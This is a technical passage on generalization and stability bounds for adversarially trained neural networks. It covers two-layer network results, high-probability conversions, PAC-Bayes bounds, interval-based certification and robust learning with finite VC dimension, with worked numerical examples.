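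The kink in this example also violates the Moreau-envelope theorem's weak convexity assumption, because the slope of the loss drops abruptly as $\theta$ rises past zero, as it does for $-|\theta|$. Smooth activations would avoid both problems and are a realistic choice. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) cites experiments in which smooth activations such as Swish outperformed ReLU under adversarial training.

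Smooth activations don't make the loss convex, though. A network that computes $\theta_1\theta_2x$ fits $x=y=1$ perfectly at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, but predicts 0 at their midpoint, $(0,0)$. This network also has no global Lipschitz constant, because its derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ is $\theta_2x$, which grows without bound as $\theta_2$ grows. Keeping the parameters in a ball, as Xing and colleagues do, makes the Lipschitz constant $L$ finite, but it can still be very large. In a network of ten layers with spectral norm 2, the gradient with respect to one layer can be $2^9 = 512$ times the length of the input. The stability bounds contain $L^2$, which would then be more than 260,000 times the squared input length.

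Non-convex theorems usually require step sizes that shrink like $1/t$, because with a constant step size the bound grows exponentially. If $\alpha\beta = 0.01$, the proof allows the distance between two runs to grow by a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 steps. Real schedules differ greatly from $1/t$. The usual 200-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10 takes about 78,000 steps with batches of 128 images. Its step sizes add up to about 4,100. A $1/t$ schedule with the same total would start with a step size of about 350 instead of 0.1 and reach half the total in the first 210 steps, or about half an epoch.

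### A two-layer network with no assumption on the data

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) replaces these general conditions with a specific network. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units and is trained for binary classification with the logistic loss. Training changes only the hidden layer, while the output weights stay fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. The activation's slope must be at most 1 and must change by at most $b$ times the change in input, which allows a smoothed ReLU but not ReLU itself. Inputs, including perturbed ones, must have length at most $C$. There are no other restrictions on the data distribution, the starting weights or the set of permitted perturbations.

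The network must also be wide enough for the amount of training:

$$m \ge b^2C^4\alpha^2(T+1)^2.$$

For a given network, this is a limit on the number of steps, so one can also read it as early stopping. If the attack always comes within $\tau$ of the highest possible loss, full-batch gradient descent on two neighbouring training sets gives parameters whose distance is at most of order

$$C\alpha\sqrt T + \frac{C\alpha T}{n} + \sqrt{\tau\alpha T}.$$

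With an exact attack, this is the convex bound of Xing and colleagues extended to a non-convex loss. Each hidden unit has a small output weight and so adds little curvature. The adversarial loss can therefore curve downward by at most $bC^2/\sqrt m$, which makes it almost convex when the network is wide enough. The remaining non-convexity multiplies the bound on the squared distance by a constant of at most $e^3$, or about 20.

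The width condition is the hardest to meet. With $b = C = 1$, 200 full-batch steps of size 0.1 require only about 400 hidden units. But a CIFAR-10 image can have a length of up to 55, and for inputs that long the same schedule requires 3.8 billion hidden units. Rescaling the images to length 1 doesn't help, because the step size must then be about 3,000 times larger for the network to learn at the same speed.

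Still, the condition allows more than "lazy" training, in which a wide network behaves like a linear model. Each hidden unit's weights move by at most $1/(bC)$ in total, so its input changes by at most $1/b$. A change of $1/b$ is enough to switch a smoothed ReLU from off to on.

Zhang and colleagues then use a convenient property of the logistic loss, which is that its slope is never larger than the loss itself. If the two runs end at most a distance $\rho$ apart and $C\rho < 1$, then

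$$\mathbb{E}[R_\varepsilon] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat R_\varepsilon]}{1-C\rho}.$$

With $C\rho = 0.1$ and a training loss of 0.2, the adversarial risk is at most 0.222. The proof that training loss becomes small requires a robust network close to the starting weights, so a good pretrained model helps. The final guarantee applies to the best step of training rather than the last, because the kinks can make training loss rise.

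The risk bound falls as fast as $1/n$ only if the number of steps and the width are both of order $n^2$. Ignoring constants, training on 50,000 images would then require 2.5 billion full-batch steps, a similar number of hidden units, and an attack that achieves a loss within 0.00002 of the maximum.

Their result for a single pass of stochastic gradient descent is more encouraging. The lowest expected adversarial risk during training exceeds that of any fixed network by at most

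$$\frac{D^2}{\alpha(T+1)}+\frac{C^2\alpha}{2}+\tau,$$

where $D$ is that network's distance from the starting weights. With 50,000 examples, $\alpha = 1/\sqrt T$, $b = C = D = 1$ and an exact attack, this is 0.007, and about 50,000 hidden units suffice. At $D = 10$ it is 0.45. Every step uses a fresh example, however, so the result doesn't cover the repeated passes during which robust overfitting appears.

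Running gradient descent on the Moreau envelope removes the $\alpha\sqrt T$ term. If each inner solution comes within $\tau'$ of the lowest penalized loss, and $p$ is the strength of the penalty, the distance between the runs is at most of order

$$\frac{C\alpha T}{n} + \alpha T\sqrt{p\tau'}.$$

The step size can be constant, whereas the general non-convex theorem for the envelope needs steps that shrink like $1/t$. But each step requires solving a whole adversarial training problem, and the final risk bound has the same order as without smoothing. The envelope stays close to the training loss only if the penalty is strong, and a strong penalty forces small steps. To run $n^2$ steps with 50,000 examples, $\tau'$ would have to be about $10^{-14}$.

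### From expected gaps to high probability

McDiarmid's inequality is the older way to turn a stability bound on the expected gap into a high-probability bound. If replacing any one of $n$ independent examples changes a quantity by at most $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the quantity exceeds its mean by at most $c\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)/2}$.

Take a loss between 0 and 1 and an algorithm whose loss at any point changes by at most $\gamma$ when one example changes. Replacing an example changes the risk by at most $\gamma$ and the average training loss by at most $\gamma + 1/n$. The generalization gap therefore changes by at most $2\gamma + 1/n$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ it is at most

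$$\gamma\Big(1+\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this multiplies $\gamma$ by 548. Xing and colleagues use a newer conversion that replaces the square root of $n$ with logarithms. If the parameters move by at most $\gamma$ with probability at least $1-\delta_0$, for every pair of neighbouring training sets, then with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta_0$ the gap is at most a constant times

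$$\gamma\,\ln n\,\ln\frac n\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here the factor is about 150, not counting the unspecified constant. At 500 examples the two factors are about equal. For ten passes of ordinary training, the newer conversion would turn the bound of 0.2 into 30. Even with the impractical schedule of 2.5 billion steps, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.0045, the converted bound is 0.67. In adversarial training, the perturbation term in $\gamma$ doesn't shrink with more data, so the logarithms make the converted bound grow with the data set.

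*Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate $\tilde{O}(1/n^2)$* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a faster high-probability bound on excess risk, as low as order $\ln^2(n)/n^2$, under stronger conditions. The loss must be smooth and Lipschitz, and it must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is near its minimum. The adversarial loss generally isn't smooth, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

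### The prior and the KL divergence

PAC-Bayes bounds already hold with high probability, but learning a useful prior leaves less data for the bound. For their CIFAR-10 networks, Mustafa and colleagues trained the prior on 35,000 images and kept 15,000 for the bound. At the same KL divergence, the square-root penalty is 1.8 times what it would be with all 50,000 images. The split therefore tightens the bound only if the learned prior reduces the divergence by a factor of more than about 3.3. A learned prior can easily do this, because without one the divergence reflects everything the network learned.

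A PAC-Bayes bound can be looser than one from an ordinary test set. Viallard and colleagues used 5,000 images both to train the posterior and to compute its bound, which was 0.065 for a vote with an averaged risk of 0.021. If they had kept those images only for testing the finished vote, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of about 0.04. The looser PAC-Bayes bound is worth accepting when the same images must be used for both training and certification.

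The posterior is a harder problem. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent produces a distribution over networks, because its result depends on the random order of the examples. In their 2026 survey, Leroux and colleagues call the KL divergence of this distribution essentially intractable and say that no usable bound is known for the optimizers used in practice. Computing the probability of a given network would require summing over every order of the data that leads to it. If training starts from fixed weights, there are also only finitely many possible results. A normal prior gives each of them probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

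The divergence is manageable for Langevin dynamics, an idealized form of training that adds Gaussian noise continuously. For real networks, researchers instead choose a posterior whose divergence they can compute, such as a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained weights. The bound then applies to networks whose weights are drawn from that posterior.

A "disintegrated" bound applies to a single network $\theta$ drawn from $Q$. For a fixed $\lambda$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw,

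$$R(\theta) \le \hat R(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}.$$

This removes the average over networks, but one still needs to know $Q(\theta)$, which is the unavailable quantity for stochastic gradient descent.

Leroux and colleagues describe stability as the solution. Recent theorems replace the divergence with a constant that limits how much replacing one training example can change the whole path of training. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on ordinary risk is at least four times the cube root of that constant. This minimum is 0.11 when the constant is $1/50{,}000$ and already above 1 when the constant is 0.03. Adversarial training is therefore a poor candidate for this method, because its known stability bounds don't shrink to zero with more data.

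### Attacks understate the training error

Nearly all these theorems bound adversarial risk by empirical adversarial risk plus a penalty. PGD gives only a lower bound on the empirical adversarial risk, so adding the penalty to the PGD value doesn't give a valid upper bound on adversarial risk.

If the true empirical adversarial risk is 50% and the penalty is 3 points, the theorem guarantees a risk of at most 53%. If PGD finds errors on only 45% of the training images, the same sum gives 48%, but the real risk could be 51%. Underestimates of this size are realistic. For the ResNet-18 that Jin and colleagues trained without their penalty, AutoAttack found almost 6 points more test error than 20-step PGD.

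Stability theorems can cover training with an inexact attack, so the problem lies in the measurement. Measured generalization gaps have a similar weakness because PGD understates both training and test error, so the measured gap can be larger or smaller than the true one.

One valid alternative is to bound the error under PGD itself. If the attack depends only on the network and the example, the indicator that PGD succeeds is an ordinary 0–1 loss, so the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to it. The resulting bound does not cover stronger attacks. Another alternative is to replace the attack with a certified upper estimate of the loss, as Mustafa and colleagues did with randomized smoothing.

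Interval bound propagation also gives an upper estimate. It replaces each input value with the interval of values the attacker may choose, then computes an interval for every unit in the network. The output interval contains every score the attacker could cause.

### Computing stability instead of assuming it

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, apply intervals to the training process. They assume no convexity, smoothness or global Lipschitz constant, and compute how far training could move if some of the examples were different. The method works as follows:

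1. It fixes the training data and all the algorithm's random choices, and picks a number $j$ of examples to replace.
2. It repeats the training with an interval for every weight. Each interval contains all the values the weight could take if someone replaced up to $j$ examples with anything at all.
3. It passes separate validation examples through the network with these interval weights. The width of the resulting loss interval limits how much the loss could change.
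4. It averages the widths and adds a correction for the limited number of validation examples.
5. It repeats this for several values of $j$, including $j=n$, which gives a finite fallback if the intervals stay bounded.

Steps 1 to 4 with a small $j$ measure stability only near one data set, while the theorem needs an average over data sets. The authors therefore borrow a device from differential privacy. They take the largest value of $U_je^{-cj}$, where $U_j$ limits the stability of every data set that differs from the real one in at most $j$ examples. The logarithm of the exact quantity behind this estimate changes by at most $c$ when one example changes, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, apart from the failure probability of the validation step,

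$$\mathbb{E}[R-\hat R] \le \max_j\big(U_je^{-cj}\big)\,\exp\left(c\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1\delta}+\frac{nc^2}{8}\right).$$

With their default $c = 1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the exponential factor is about 3.9.

The certified models are small. The MNIST model classifies digits as odd or even. It has a single hidden layer of 4 to 32 units and is trained on 500 images, each represented by 50 numbers computed from it. For ImageNet, the method certifies only a small classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18. For language models, it certifies a classifier with 16 hidden units that detects hate speech from the outputs of frozen models such as Gemma-4-E2B. With 500 examples, 100 training steps and 100 values of $j$, computing a bound takes 2.0 to 3.5 seconds.

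Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other valid bounds, though they show the values only in plots. Estimates that use numerical approximations were sometimes similar to these bounds or smaller, but one repeatedly fell below the true gap. They also show that their method still applies at larger learning rates, where the step-size condition of Hardt and colleagues fails.

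The intervals widen quickly with depth. If five successive layers each multiply their input by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the output can be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.61 times the input. Clipping the gradients to smaller limits gave tighter bounds. With the usual settings of 200 steps, a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping limit of 0.1, no weight can move by more than 1 during training.

With 1,000 validation examples and 100 values of $j$, the validation correction also adds at least 0.019 times the full loss range, which the exponential factor raises to about 0.075 times the range. The guarantee bounds the expected gap. A version for the actual training set multiplies the loss change by about 56 when $n = 500$, and uses the change that could occur if all 500 examples were replaced.

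All of this is for ordinary risk. One could extend it to adversarial risk by using intervals for the inputs as well as the weights, in both training and validation. But the loss interval would then have a positive width even if no training example changed, so the bound wouldn't approach zero with more data.

### Robust learning from a finite VC dimension

Two papers from 2026 require only that the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension $v$, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in 100 dimensions, $v$ is 101. The papers place no conditions on the loss, the data distribution or the perturbations.

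Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that some learner satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\varepsilon \le R^*+K\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*(v+\ln\frac1\delta)}{n}}+\frac{v+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right),$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest adversarial risk in the class and $K$ is a constant. If a perfectly robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed is proportional to $v$ and to the inverse of the target risk. Otherwise it grows at most with the inverse square of the permitted excess risk. Ordinary learning has the same worst-case rates, so robustness costs at most a constant factor more data. The previous bound could be exponential in $v$. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently proved the result for the case with a perfectly robust classifier, slightly earlier.

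Minimizing the empirical adversarial risk once can fail no matter how much data there is, even when $v = 1$. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead minimize it on every subset of the training data and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Each classifier may be vulnerable to some perturbation of a new input, but a perturbation must fool at least half of them at once to change the vote.

Their proof for the perfectly robust case uses a counting argument to bound the number of training examples that the vote gets wrong, under some perturbation, when that example is left out. For each such example, at least half the classifiers trained without it fail on that perturbation, while every classifier trained with it succeeds. A failure therefore means that the example was missing from that classifier's training subset. A classifier with many such failures must come from one of relatively few subsets,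 and a finite VC dimension limits the number of different failure patterns. Together, these limits imply that there are at most $60v$ such examples.

For linear classifiers in 100 dimensions trained on 50,000 examples, the bound $60v/n$ gives an error rate of about 12%. The bound is useless for large networks, because their VC dimension $v$ grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. If $v$ is 11 million, bringing $60v/n$ down to 1 would take 660 million examples.

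The exact vote is infeasible because it needs $2^n$ classifiers. A random sample of subsets is enough, and the number required depends on the dual VC dimension, which measures how many ways inputs can divide up the classifiers. For linear classifiers this dimension is about $v$, but it can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$. Montasser proves that some classes need that many classifiers. With even one fewer, a learner that relies on such minimizations can have an adversarial risk above 20% with probability at least one third, regardless of the amount of data. At $v = 20$, this requires about two million training runs, although they can run in parallel.

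Each of those runs must also find a classifier with the lowest possible empirical adversarial risk. No known method does this efficiently for deep networks. Adversarial training with PGD is a heuristic substitute, so the theorem doesn't cover a vote among networks trained that way.
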